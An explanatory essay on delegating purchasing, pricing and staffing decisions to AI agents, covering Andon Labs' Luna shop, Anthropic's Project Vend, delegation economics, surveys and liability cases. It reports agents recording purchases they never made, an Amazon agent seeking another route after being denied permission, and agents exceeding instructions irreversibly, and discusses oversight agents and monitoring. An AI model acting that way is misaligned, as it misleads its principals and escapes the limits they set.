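# Giving AI agents authority over purchasing, pricing and staffing, and what small trials can show first

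## What it means to give an AI agent executive authority

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as email, a web browser and a payment card, to pursue a goal over many steps. The start-up Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco for one such agent, named Luna. Luna received a $100,000 budget, a company card and internet access, and was told to set up the shop and run it profitably. Luna picked the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and hired the staff, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026).

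Luna had executive authority, which is the power to commit an organisation's money, set its prices or decide its staffing without a person approving each decision first. Andon Labs was the principal, the person or organisation that an agent acts for and that bears the losses. Companies have long given this power to human managers, under controls that economists have studied for decades. Much of the debate over AI agents is about which of those controls still work when the manager is software.

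### How such an agent works

A language model on its own only produces text. Ordinary software around the model, which engineers call a harness, turns some of that text into actions. *A guide to the anatomy of effective commerce agents* (Shazal and Koen, 2026) describes the core of such a system as one model in a loop, reasoning about a goal, acting through a tool and observing the result until it reaches the goal.

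The parts are easy to see in a small office shop that Andon Labs and the AI company Anthropic ran for about a month in 2025 with an agent nicknamed Claudius. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent's written instructions stated that it owned a vending machine, should make a profit, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Its tools let it search the web, write to wholesalers, talk to customers on the messaging service Slack, keep notes, and change prices at the checkout.

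Suppose a customer asks for a drink that the shop does not stock. The harness gives the model the message, along with its instructions and the recent history. The model requests a web search, the harness runs it and adds the results to the text, and the model reads them and writes to a wholesaler. When the wholesaler replies, the loop continues, and the model sets a price, places the order and writes itself a note about the delivery date. A payment card is one more tool the model can use in this loop. No person has to approve the purchase unless somebody builds that step in.

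The notes matter because a model can take into account only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. A month of shop records would not fit, so the agent has to store what falls outside the window and look it up later, which it may fail to do. For example, Luna wrote an attendance policy for its staff and lost track of it, and months later Andon Labs had to tell it to search its memory for the rules.

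Larger operations divide the work among several agents. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes shops and cafés in which a lead agent directs sub-agents for procurement, customer communications and logistics. A sub-agent can have its own context window, which leaves the lead agent's window free for other matters, but each handoff between them loses information. Shazal and Koen found that in several companies a single agent with well-organised instructions did better than a team of specialist agents.

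### Advice, orders and executive authority

*Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) breaks a decision into four steps: initiation (making a proposal), ratification (choosing which proposals to go ahead with), implementation (carrying out the chosen proposals) and monitoring (measuring the results and rewarding or penalising the people responsible). An agent that recommends a supplier only initiates, and one that pays an invoice after a manager has approved it only implements. An agent with executive authority initiates, ratifies and implements, which leaves people with monitoring at most.

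Fama and Jensen would have expected trouble from this arrangement. They hypothesised that when decision-makers do not bear a major share of the financial consequences, organisations survive by having someone else ratify and monitor the decisions. An owner-manager can safely combine all four steps because the money at risk is largely their own. An AI agent has no money at risk. Andon Labs pays the shop's rent, although Luna declared in *On Running a Real Business*, a blog post about the shop, that it owned the outcomes.

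The comparison needs care because Fama and Jensen had self-interested human managers in mind. Claudius gained nothing by giving away stock and discounts, and Anthropic suspects that training Claudius to be helpful made it too willing to agree to requests, though the principal loses money either way. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, points to a second difference: professional duty and the fear of losing a job or a reputation also restrain employees, and these have no straightforward equivalent in software. A rule that two people must sign a payment does have an equivalent, because a programmer can require an independent approval.

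*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats an agent's autonomy as a design decision separate from its capability. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run unattended on a narrow task. The paper ranks agents by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) summarizes these levels, explaining that an agent with an approver asks for approval only in specified risky situations, while an observer can only monitor the agent. Executive authority therefore begins at the approver level, where the agent makes every decision outside the specified situations without asking.

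### Formal and real authority

An organisation chart may not show who actually decides. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A principal with formal authority can always overrule a subordinate, but if she knows much less than he does and their aims are not too far apart, she will usually approve what he proposes, which gives him the real authority.

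Their model makes this exact. The principal learns what the available projects are worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate with probability *e*. Her best project would earn her *B*. His favourite would earn her α*B* on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well their interests agree. Leaving aside the cost of investigating, her expected gain if she keeps the right to decide is

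*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*.

The first term covers the cases in which she is informed and picks her own best project, the second those in which she is not and approves his. If she gives the right away, her expected gain is

*e*α*B* + (1 − *e*)*EB*.

Subtracting the second expression from the first, with *E* and *e* held fixed, gives *Ee*(1 − α)*B*, which is what the right to decide is worth to her. If *B* is $1,000, *e* is 0.9, α is 0.8 and she informs herself about half of the proposals, the right is worth $90 per decision. If she informs herself about one in twenty, it is worth $9, and an approver who never informs herself gets no value from it.

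Two features of the model need adjusting for AI agents. Aghion and Tirole assume that the subordinate's favourite project never harms the principal, so blind approval is sensible. It is much less sensible if the agent sometimes proposes something ruinous. They also find that a human subordinate works harder to gather information when nobody can overrule him, but there is no obvious reason why a language model should. Their account of overload applies better to AI agents. A principal investigates each decision less when she has more of them to supervise and when they are more urgent, and Luna, by its own account, makes dozens a day.

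Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a later phase of the office shop, in which the company installed a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive over Claudius and required its approval for all financial decisions. Seymour refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but granted about eight times as many. Discounts fell by about 80%, while refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Seymour held formal authority over these concessions, but because it approved most requests, most of the real authority stayed with Claudius. Both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many of the same blind spots, so Seymour added little independent knowledge to the decisions.

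But the refusal rate is only a rough measure. Aghion and Tirole note that subordinates do not bother to propose what they expect a superior to reject, so an approver who seldom refuses may still have a lot of influence. It also matters what the approver knew and who started the process. When Luna recommended dismissing a worker, staff at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, but they had also prompted Luna to consider the matter. People therefore held much of the real authority as well as the formal authority.

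Luna's post lists routine decisions at the shop that no human approved beforehand: orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, and changes to staff schedules. An agent's description of its own independence is weak evidence, though, and The Next Web concluded in August 2026 that every important decision so far had followed a human prompt. Both accounts could be true if Luna made the small decisions and people stepped in on the large ones.

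### Purchasing, pricing and staffing

The decisions a company might delegate differ in how easily the company can undo them, who suffers from a mistake, and how soon anyone notices it.

| | What the agent commits | Can the principal undo it? | Who bears a mistake? | When does it show? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing | Suppliers, quantities, contract terms | Often for standard goods, seldom for custom goods or leases | Mostly the principal | On delivery, or when goods fail to sell |
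| Pricing | Prices, discounts, refunds, store credit | Future prices at once, completed sales seldom | The principal if prices are too low, customers if they are too high | Quickly for sales below cost, slowly for lost customers |
| Staffing | Interviews, offers, schedules, warnings, dismissals | Schedules easily, dismissals and rejections hardly | Workers and applicants first, then the principal | After weeks or months, sometimes never |

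Purchasing authority can cover both small orders and long-term commitments. Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the 999 spare ones on the shop floor, a cheap and obvious error. Good Morning America put the shop's rent at around $7,500 a month, or about $270,000 over three years, which is 2.7 times Luna's budget. Andon Labs signed the lease itself, but an agent with the power to sign one could commit its principal to far more than the balance in its account.

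A wrong price is easy to correct but applies to every sale until someone corrects it. How soon anyone notices depends on the agent's records. Claudius at first quoted prices for metal cubes without research and sold them below cost. Anthropic later changed the inventory system so the agent could always see what it had paid.

An agent's staffing mistakes first harm people who had no part in the decision to use it. These mistakes can also take a long time to show. The worker whom Andon Labs dismissed had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and The Next Web reports that Luna spent months on warnings and extra training before it recommended dismissal. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, thought a human boss would probably have dismissed the worker much sooner. A company may never discover that it wrongly rejected an applicant, because it does not find out how that person would have performed.

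Human organisations already delegate some of these decisions more readily than others. Aghion and Tirole observe that firms very often leave purchasing to their divisions but keep central control of matters that affect the whole firm, such as advertising and bargaining with unions. An unlawful dismissal also affects the whole firm, so letting an agent reorder stock is not in itself a reason to let it dismiss people.

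### Approval, limits and trials

Under prior approval, a person must agree before the agent's decision takes effect. Shazal and Koen recommend enforcing this in code, because a model may not follow a written instruction. In their design, the agent can only propose a price change or a campaign. The system numbers each proposal, applies it only after a person has approved that number, and rechecks it against the current limits when applying it. Anthropic used a simpler method in the second phase of its shop. It gave Claudius no access to a payment interface, so every purchase had to go through a person.

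Later audit means a person checks all or some of the decisions after they have taken effect. Aghion and Tirole analyse a version of this, which they call contingent delegation. Stopping a project already under way has a cost, *c*, and the principal steps in only when she would gain more than *c*, so smaller mistakes stand. Where *c* is very high, as with a dismissal or a custom order, the audit can do little except inform the next decision.

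A spending limit caps what an agent can commit without asking. In December 2025, Anthropic ran an office marketplace in which agents bought and sold belongings for employees, with $100 to spend per agent. Anthropic's *Project Deal* records 186 deals. The cap limited what an agent could pay, but it did not stop the agent from selling its owner's snowboard too cheaply. Limits also have to apply to the running total, because an agent may retry a request or send several at once. With a limit of only $500 per order, an agent could still spend $5,000 by placing ten orders.

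A staged autonomy trial combines these controls. The agent receives limited authority over real resources, and the principal widens or withdraws that authority according to the results. Shajari stresses that authority must be able to shrink as well as grow, and that it may need to shrink even when the agent has not changed. A trading agent that did well in calm markets might have to return to smaller positions or mandatory approval when prices become volatile, because its good results came from different conditions. Shajari has tested this scheme only in simulated trading. Those tests show that software can enforce such changes, but not how much harm the changes would prevent in a business.

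The handover is the point at which the agent's decisions in some area no longer need prior approval. It can come early for restocking and much later, or never, for dismissals. Decisions can still be audited after the handover.

People take three positions on whether and when to hand authority to agents. Andon Labs builds organisations in which agents make the decisions. Its Y Combinator profile, *Andon Labs*, dismisses safety from humans in the loop as "a mirage", and the company looks for safety in other controls. Others would keep the final decision with people, and some researchers whom Feng and colleagues cite go further and argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. Shajari and others take a middle position and would let an agent's authority grow or shrink with the evidence, up to a limit that the principal sets.

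## The case for letting agents decide

Andon Labs' case for removing people from decisions starts with a prediction that models will keep improving until agents work at least 1,000 times faster than people. Co-founder Axel Backlund made this prediction in *Autonomous Organizations*, an August 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He said companies would then have no incentive to keep a person in the loop to approve what the agent does. Lukas Petersson added that automating only part of a business brings limited gains, because the people who remain soon become bottlenecks. Andon Labs therefore hands over every part of an organisation to agents at once. Petersson treats the agents' failures as information about how far off the fully automated company still is.

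The founders predict this future without saying they want it. When Luna's shop opened in April 2026, Andon Labs wrote that "this future is coming regardless" and that it would rather run such a business first, while monitoring every interaction. The post, quoted in blooloop's *Andon Market*, also promised the shop's workers guaranteed pay and full legal protection. Andon Labs warned that these guarantees would not last because "humans will not be able to stay in the loop". Petersson presents the shop as a way to make the public think about this while people can still shape the outcome, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*.

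Andon Labs wants software to replace human approval. On its Y Combinator job page, the company predicts that by 2027 the only software anyone needs around a model will be safety protocols to align and control it. Its *Safety Report August 2025* describes an early version, in which separate oversight agents read the shop agents' messages and flag obvious misconduct as it happens. A reasoning model later reviews the full history.

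In that report, Andon Labs judged its agents "clearly not ready for managing businesses by themselves". Nine months later, Petersson said at a Fortune magazine conference that he did not think humans could do much better than the agent running the office vending machine, Lichtenberg reports. He estimated that AI could already replace the decision-makers at a vending company, and could do the same at a company like Walmart in two years and in health care in five. Andon Labs has a stake in such forecasts because AI companies pay it to test their models.

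Others argue for delegation on narrower grounds. Their reasons and Andon Labs' concern the burden of approval, the speed of agents, competition and human error.

### When approval costs more than it saves

Approval takes a manager's time and delays the decision. Suppose a manager who earns $60 an hour spends five minutes on each order, so each check costs $5. If one order in 200 is wrong and the average mistake costs $100, even perfect checking saves only 50 cents per order, and the company would do better to accept the mistakes.

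Real approvers also miss things, and miss more over time. Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, says that people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions do a good job at first, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*, he compares this to a hospital emergency room, where a new nurse responds to every alarm, but after weeks of false alarms discipline slips and someone misses a real emergency. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, a tired approver still has formal authority but no longer has real authority.

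The investors Park and Shih (2026) argue in *Margin of Safety #59* that current agents also burn out the people who monitor them, because these people stay accountable for work they no longer control. IBM has warned that putting a human in the loop can amount to "liability laundering", and it calls instead for human accountability at every stage of AI development. Amazon's alternative is to hold the person who deployed an agent responsible for what it does. Each agent has its own identity in the logs, a maximum set of permissions and fixed rules against destructive actions.

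The cost argument depends on errors being both rare and small, and it is hard to confirm that they are small. Suppose one order in 10,000 also loses $100,000. That adds $10 to the average loss per order, so a perfect check that costs $5 is now worth $10.50. Yet the company could process thousands of orders without seeing such a loss, and checking would look like a waste of money from its records.

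Amazon has also gone back to more review in at least one area. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, internal documents described a "trend of incidents" linked to AI-assisted code changes, and the company lost orders and revenue. It responded by requiring extra reviews by senior engineers. Amazon said that only one incident involved AI tools directly, and that an engineer had followed bad advice an agent took from an outdated internal wiki. If so, a person could have stopped the mistake and didn't, which supports Brandwine's doubts. But Amazon added senior reviewers for one risky kind of change, so it evidently still expected review to catch some mistakes.

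### Speed and volume

Some operations make more decisions than people could approve. Zach Maybury, chief technology officer of the betting company DraftKings, said his company already handles trillions of transactions and that agents dealing directly with other agents will add more. "We will never have enough humans to insert in all those loops," he told a conference in June 2026 (Oreskovic, 2026, *How to run a company*). Anthony Moisant, chief information and security officer of the job site Indeed, made a similar point about his company, which serves 645 million job seekers and 3.5 million employers. In computer security, waiting for approval can itself be dangerous. Francis deSouza, chief operating officer of Google Cloud, says the industry has moved to a defence that AI leads and humans oversee.

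Few shops or offices work at that scale. Luna makes dozens of decisions a day by its own account, and at five minutes each a person could approve fifty of them in about four hours, though that might not be worth the wages. Faster decisions also bring little benefit when the next step is slow, as when an agent picks a supplier in a second but still has to wait days for the delivery.

Agents, too, can handle only so much work. Petersson acknowledges that an agent "gets a bit overwhelmed" by a hundred parallel requests. An agent that bought supplies for about 25 Fortune journalists recorded purchases it had never made.

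Speed also makes it harder to audit decisions afterward. With only seven vending machines, Andon Labs already found it unsustainable for people to read everything its agents produced. Its oversight agents see only a small part of each history and often cannot tell whether the shop's agent is telling the truth. If agents do work 1,000 times faster than people, people will be able to audit only a sample of the decisions, and an agent could repeat a mistake many times before an audit finds it.

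Maybury and Moisant would both keep controls on agents. Maybury wants "governance that can scale", and Moisant recommends constantly testing AI processes to compare their results with the intended ones. Their argument is a good reason to replace case-by-case approval with limits and tests in high-volume work. It is much weaker for decisions such as signing a lease or dismissing a worker, which a company makes rarely and can make slowly.

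### Competition

According to Lichtenberg, Petersson thinks the threat to established companies is new ones that "basically have no humans in them at all". Such a company can charge less because it doesn't pay managers or wait for them to decide. Its rivals must then delegate to agents too or lose customers. Brandwine describes a milder form of this pressure at Amazon, which weighs the risk of using untested software against the risk of falling behind.

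This competitive pressure varies with the decision. Skipping a check that costs $5 saves a company 5% on a $100 order but only 0.1% on a $5,000 order. Leaving aside the cost of delay, companies are therefore under much more pressure to delegate small purchases than large ones, where a mistake would also cost more.

There is little evidence that agent-run companies can already undercut others. In Latent Space's 2026 podcast *Reality*, Backlund said the businesses agents could run at the time, such as acting as a middleman or sending unsolicited sales emails, were "sloppy". When Andon Labs told its office agent, Bengt, to make a small sum of money, Bengt signed up to the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit as both a worker and a customer, looking for a price difference to exploit. It also tried to sell simple graphics for $100 each, which Petersson said provided no value.

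Gartner (2026) offers some support from larger companies. In its survey, high-performing supply chain organisations had adopted AI agents significantly more than others, including in procurement. But successful companies can afford to try more new technology, so their success may have led them to adopt agents.

Even if Petersson correctly predicts what companies will do, that does not show they should do it. Each company might delegate because its rivals have, even though all of them would have preferred to keep human approval. Some of the savings may also come from leaving other people worse off. Andon Labs describes one such harm when it warns that guarantees for workers will become "intractable". A law requiring every company to have a person approve dismissals would remove most of the competitive disadvantage of doing so. Petersson does not seem to think the future is entirely fixed,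 since he said on the podcast that a pause in AI development becomes more feasible once people see what agents can do.

The threat of competition gives an individual company a reason to find out early what agents can do. Petersson advises large companies to build a "shadow copy" of themselves, let an AI run it alongside the real business, and see where it fails. A company can do this without giving the agent any executive authority.

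### Human error

Human managers order too much stock, set bad prices and hire the wrong people. Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (2025) points out that keeping people in the loop assumes they make better decisions than AI, which "isn't always true". Stefano Soatto, a computer scientist at UCLA and a vice president at Amazon Web Services, told Axios that "not all humans are trustworthy". So it would be unreasonable to reject an agent merely because it makes mistakes.

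Agents should be judged against a human baseline, the measured performance of competent people doing the same job under the same conditions. If an agent gets 3% of orders wrong and the manager it would replace gets 5% wrong, the agent is better, provided their mistakes cost about the same.

An average error rate doesn't show how much each mistake costs or how far it spreads. An agent's mistakes may not cost the same as a person's. In 2025, one of Andon Labs' agents offered a customer a Tesla Cybertruck for $1, a mistake the company said a human would never make. An agent's mistakes can also spread further. Two managers usually have different weaknesses, but copies of one agent share theirs, so a customer who discovers how to get a discount from one shop can try the same trick in every other shop that uses the agent.

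Claims that agents match people should also be based on measurements of human performance. Petersson's remark about the office vending machine was an opinion. He said on the Latent Space podcast that models were still "way worse than what the human would do" in Andon Labs' simulated vending business, but the human figure there was the company's best guess. Both statements could be true because they concern different tasks, but neither is based on such a measurement.

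Measuring this is easier in some jobs than in others. Diya Jolly, the chief product and technology officer of the accounting software company Xero, would let an agent "go pretty far" where there is a clear right answer, because the company can test the results. She finds it much harder to take people out of decisions that need judgement. By her standard, matching invoices to orders is a good task to delegate, unlike choosing between two job applicants.

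### What companies already delegate

Companies have let software buy and price goods for decades. A replenishment system orders more of a product when the stock falls below a set level. Airlines, hotels and online shops use software that changes prices in response to demand or rivals' prices. Staff set the rules and limits but don't approve each order or price.

Backlund says a fixed algorithm could also do a good job of running a vending machine, by tracking what sells well and reordering it by automated email. The reason to use an agent is the additional work that he says a great operator would do: negotiating lower prices, building relationships with suppliers and expanding to new machines.

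The success of older automation is weak evidence for agents, because a replenishment system can order too many cans of cola but cannot enter another line of business. When a customer asked one of Andon Labs' vending agents for language-processing algorithms, the agent drafted an email to MIT about licensing them. A human reviewer stopped the email.

Brandwine describes the same difference at Amazon. An agent told to upgrade a database may fix on deleting it and building a new one. If told it lacks permission, the agent looks for another way to do the same thing. Amazon has had better results from also explaining what harm the action would cause, but a reorder rule needs no such explanation. Narrow rules limit what the software can try, although pricing algorithms may still end up colluding.

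AI agents have begun to take over parts of purchasing and hiring. The research company Foundry surveyed 240 senior procurement leaders for Zycus, which sells procurement software, and found that 82% were open to having agents negotiate purchases for them and 6% already had agents doing this. In hiring, Amazon sells an AI recruiter that conducts voice interviews with no human in the loop, according to Platformer's *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns*.

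A company can give its agent a card and a budget, but sellers and banks may still turn the agent away. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) reports that retailers disagree about how much access shopping agents should have to their websites, and that Amazon blocks outside agents. Revell's *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams* (2026) reports that a group of global banks has warned that agents buying for consumers could expose card details and weaken payment security.

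Finance chiefs have been cautious about giving agents authority. In a July 2025 survey of finance chiefs at large companies, 12% said their companies were using or piloting AI agents, and none of these adopters would allow substantial or full autonomy (PYMNTS, 2025). In a later survey, 52% would let AI recommend changes to payment timing if people made the final decision (PYMNTS, 2025).

By September 2026, 77% of the 1,434 finance leaders Deloitte surveyed were comfortable with agents making some decisions autonomously, but only 14% were comfortable with fully autonomous agents for more critical decisions. Of the respondents, 55% required some human oversight, according to Constellation Research's *CFOs taking on more AI oversight, says Deloitte* (2026). The two companies asked different questions of different people, so the change since 2025 may be smaller than it looks.

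A survey outside finance shows a similar gap between using agents and trusting them to work alone. Gartner (2025) surveyed 360 managers responsible for business software. Three quarters were piloting, deploying or using some form of AI agent, but only 15% were considering, piloting or deploying agents that need no human oversight. In a later Gartner survey of 469 senior executives, 27% of the chief executives expected their organisations to run mainly without human intervention by the end of 2028, according to Kaohoon International's *Gartner Survey Reveals 80% of CEOs Say AI Will Force Operational Capability*. Digital Commerce 360 reports that Gartner also predicts agents will handle 90% of purchases between businesses within three years.

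Most of these figures measure what executives would accept or expect, and none measures how many companies let agents spend money without approval. The closest is Foundry's 6%, from a vendor-funded survey. The true share may be even lower, because a company can let an agent negotiate a purchase but have a person sign the contract.

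## The case for keeping the final decision with people

A company that lets an agent negotiate but has a person sign the contract is roughly following the advice of people who oppose full autonomy. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that the more control a user gives up to an agent, the more risk people face. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) takes the same position. Lawyers and economists have added arguments about what any instruction leaves out, who is responsible for an agent's mistakes, and what happens if most companies delegate at once.

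### Risk and control

Mitchell and colleagues rank AI systems by how much the model controls what a program does. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the next two levels, the model chooses which path the program takes, and then which tools it uses. A multi-step agent also decides when to continue and when to stop, but people still decide which tools it has. At the top level, the only one they call "fully autonomous", the model writes and runs new code.

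An agent that can use only the tools its developers built, such as a browser and a payment card, is one level below the top level of autonomy, even if nobody approves its purchases. The paper's main conclusion therefore does not rule out giving agents executive authority, but its reasons for expecting risk to rise with autonomy still apply.

One reason to keep the final decision with people is that the chance of a mistake grows with each step an agent takes. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will complete a 20-step purchase without a mistake only about 82% of the time. Another reason is that wider access allows greater damage. An agent that can pay from a bank account can also drain it, and so can an outsider who hijacks the agent. People also tend to trust a system that is usually right, even when it makes a mistake.

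Mitchell and colleagues wrote that technology companies had held back agents that buy things on their own because of this danger. That restraint has since weakened. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* describes agents that find and complete purchases without oversight.

The paper's evidence is fairly thin. Mitchell and colleagues collected statements about agents from product descriptions, surveys, news articles and research, sorted them under values such as accuracy, privacy and safety, and judged how greater autonomy affects each value. They did not measure how much harm agents cause at each level of autonomy. They also found that some benefits, including efficiency, grow with autonomy, so a company cannot decide how much autonomy to allow by looking only at the rising risk. They see "no clear benefit" in the highest level and prefer systems that leave people some control.

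In 1980, computers falsely reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems. This is a strong argument for a human check when a mistake would be catastrophic and there is time to look. It is a much weaker argument for having someone approve every routine purchase, such as an order of coffee.

### Instructions have gaps

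*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the objective that a developer gives an AI system with a contract between people. An ideal contract would set the agent's reward for every action in every possible situation, so that the agent always earned most by serving the principal. Economists call this a complete contingent contract, and in practice nobody can write one. People cannot foresee every situation, drafting terms for those they do foresee costs money, and courts cannot verify everything that matters. Even an order for 100 pounds of peas at $200 leaves some terms unstated. The buyer does not mean to pay for rotten peas, and the seller does not promise to deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop.

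An instruction to an AI agent has gaps for the same reasons. Suppose a café owner tells an agent to buy 100 pounds of coffee beans each week from the cheapest supplier and spend no more than $800 on them. One supplier offers the lowest price, $600 a week, if the café signs up for a year. That is well under the limit, but it commits the owner to $31,200. Another supplier is cheap because its beans expire in a month. If the café closes for two weeks of repairs, an agent following the instruction will still buy 200 pounds of beans.

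A competent human buyer would handle situations that the instructions don't cover. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain that an employee's contract includes implied terms, which the employee infers from law and custom. They imagine a worker paid for each box carried across a room. When a vase appears in the way, the worker walks around it, although the contract never mentions vases, because breaking it could mean paying for the damage, losing the job or feeling ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no reason to avoid the vase.

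The café owner could add a rule against buying beans within 60 days of their expiry date. But the rule would block a good purchase if a street festival were coming and the café could sell a cheap batch in one weekend. Likewise, in the vase example, if the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need, the worker should keep going and let the vase break. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that listing a community's norms is as impossible as writing a complete contract. They think an AI system will instead need to predict what people would condemn in a given case.

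They were writing about systems that learn from a numerical reward. Today's language models have learned a lot about human norms from text, and a good one would probably question the year-long coffee contract. But *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) argues that complete contracts are still infeasible, because real applications are too complex for anyone to specify every case. A model can also fail to apply a norm it has learned. Luna, for example, put its spare toilet seat covers on the shop floor. It had no instruction against this, but most human shopkeepers would not have needed one.

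The fear of sanctions is harder to reproduce in an AI agent. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest a built-in penalty for actions that the system predicts people would judge wrong, as a rough substitute for guilt. The penalty can work only as well as the system predicts those judgments.

A company might let the agent decide ordinary cases and refer unusual ones to a person. But the agent has to recognise that a case is unusual, and it will make its worst mistakes when it doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider whether a strategic system's willingness to ask for help could show that its aims match its principal's. They warn that the number of requests is not sufficient evidence, since a system could ask about choices where it expects agreement and act alone on the rest.

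Prior approval avoids this problem because a person sees every case. It works only if the person notices what is wrong, and reviewers often miss errors. An approval form that showed only the supplier, quantity and weekly price would hide the year-long commitment.

When a contract doesn't cover a situation, somebody needs the right to decide. In the standard theory of incomplete contracts, that right should go to the party whose decisions matter more for the joint profit, which is sometimes the agent rather than the principal. The best solution is then to sell the agent the business, so that it collects the profits and bears the losses. An AI agent has no money to buy the business or cover its losses, so a company that gives it the right to decide still bears those losses itself.

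### Who answers for the agent

Nobody can sue or jail an AI agent, and dismissing one does not punish it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a human agent owes the principal loyalty and care, and that the law enforces these duties through remedies against the agent. A purchasing manager who takes bribes from a supplier may have to repay the money and may go to prison. If an AI agent favours the wrong supplier, the company can switch it off but cannot recover any money from it.

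The usual reply is that the company is still liable, so someone with money to lose answers for every decision. In Moffatt v. Air Canada, a 2024 case before a tribunal in British Columbia, a man sought a refund after the airline's chatbot gave him incorrect advice about bereavement fares. Air Canada in effect suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission" (quoted by Low, 2024, in the email discussion *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and awarded $650.88 in damages, according to Thompson (2024), in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on people's liability for their pre-programmed tools.

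A German court has since rejected the same defence. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that a medical chatbot allegedly described the practice's two doctors as specialists in aesthetic medicine, which they were not. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm held the doctors responsible, whatever data had gone into the chatbot, and allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. Both cases concerned a chatbot's statements rather than its purchases, and neither involved a large loss or a top court.

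For purchases, contract law matters more. Most US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which predates language models. Under *Section 14* of the Massachusetts version, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that AI agents can probably bind the people they act for. *Artificial acceptance*, by the law firm Cripps, reaches a similar conclusion for the UK. It treats the AI system as an instrument of its user, who is bound by the terms the system accepts, whether or not the user has read them. So the café owner would probably have to honour the year-long coffee contract.

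In 2025, California also enacted AB 316, which bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". DLA Piper notes that the defendant can still offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. A company might therefore argue that it could not have foreseen what its agent did, but that argument gets weaker as more failures are published. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), incidents in which agents exceeded their instructions and took irreversible actions mean that deployers know, or ought to know, that such harm can happen.

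A company that lets an agent make purchases could not rely with much confidence on a Chinese ruling that seems to point the other way. A chatbot gave a user the wrong address for a university campus, promised to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and invited him to sue. He did, and the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed his claim in January 2026. Chinese courts make AI providers pay for such errors only when the provider was at fault, according to Ivy Liang, a lawyer at Gowling WLG. But the court also noted that the developer had not authorised the system to make commitments on its behalf, Sixth Tone reports, whereas a company that gives an agent a payment card and tells it to buy stock has given some authorisation.

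The law on AI agents that make purchases is still unsettled. In August 2026, in Amazon v. Perplexity, a US appeals court vacated a preliminary injunction and sent the case back to the lower court, according to Alex Goryachev. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) says the decision makes claims under computer-access laws harder to sustain when an agent works through a customer's own account and device, but retailers may still bring contract and tort claims. The dispute is about access to a website, so the decision does not settle who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing. The European Commission announced in 2025 that it was withdrawing its proposed AI Liability Directive.

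### What liability leaves open

A company that is liable for a loss can pay only what it has. Suppose a company with $100,000 in assets could save $5,000 a year by letting its agent act without human approval, but this would create a 1% chance each year of a $1 million loss to its customers. The expected harm is $10,000 a year, twice the saving. If limited liability protects the owners' other property, they can lose only the company's $100,000, so their expected cost is $1,000 a year and their expected gain is $4,000. Compulsory insurance could correct this incentive if the premium reflected the full risk. Without such insurance, requiring human approval might prevent losses that the company could never repay.

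*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes how an owner may escape liability by arguing that they neither controlled nor foresaw the agent's decision, which leaves the owner with the benefits and other people with the risk. California's law closes part of this gap but still lets the owner argue that the decision was unforeseeable. The paper adds that some agents may have no identifiable human sponsor, which would leave nobody to sue.

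Even when an agent has an owner, a victim may struggle to identify them. *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, a JURIST commentary by an Iranian lawyer, describes RentAHuman, a platform where AI agents post small tasks, choose workers and pay them. The platform says more than 776,000 people have signed up. An unpaid worker's contract could be with the agent's developer, the company that holds the account, or the platform. The commentary also describes a hypothetical agent that splits the stalking of one person into many harmless-looking errands, so that none of the workers knows the purpose. Anyone who ordered the stalking would be an obvious defendant, but an agent with a broad, lawful goal could also produce an unlawful task that its owner never wrote or expected. Criminal liability generally depends on intent, knowledge or recklessness, so a prosecutor might then have nobody to charge.

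Liability also gives a company too little reason to fix mistakes that cost each customer only a small amount. Moffatt went to a tribunal over a few hundred dollars, but many customers would not, and an agent can repeat a small mistake thousands of times before anyone complains.

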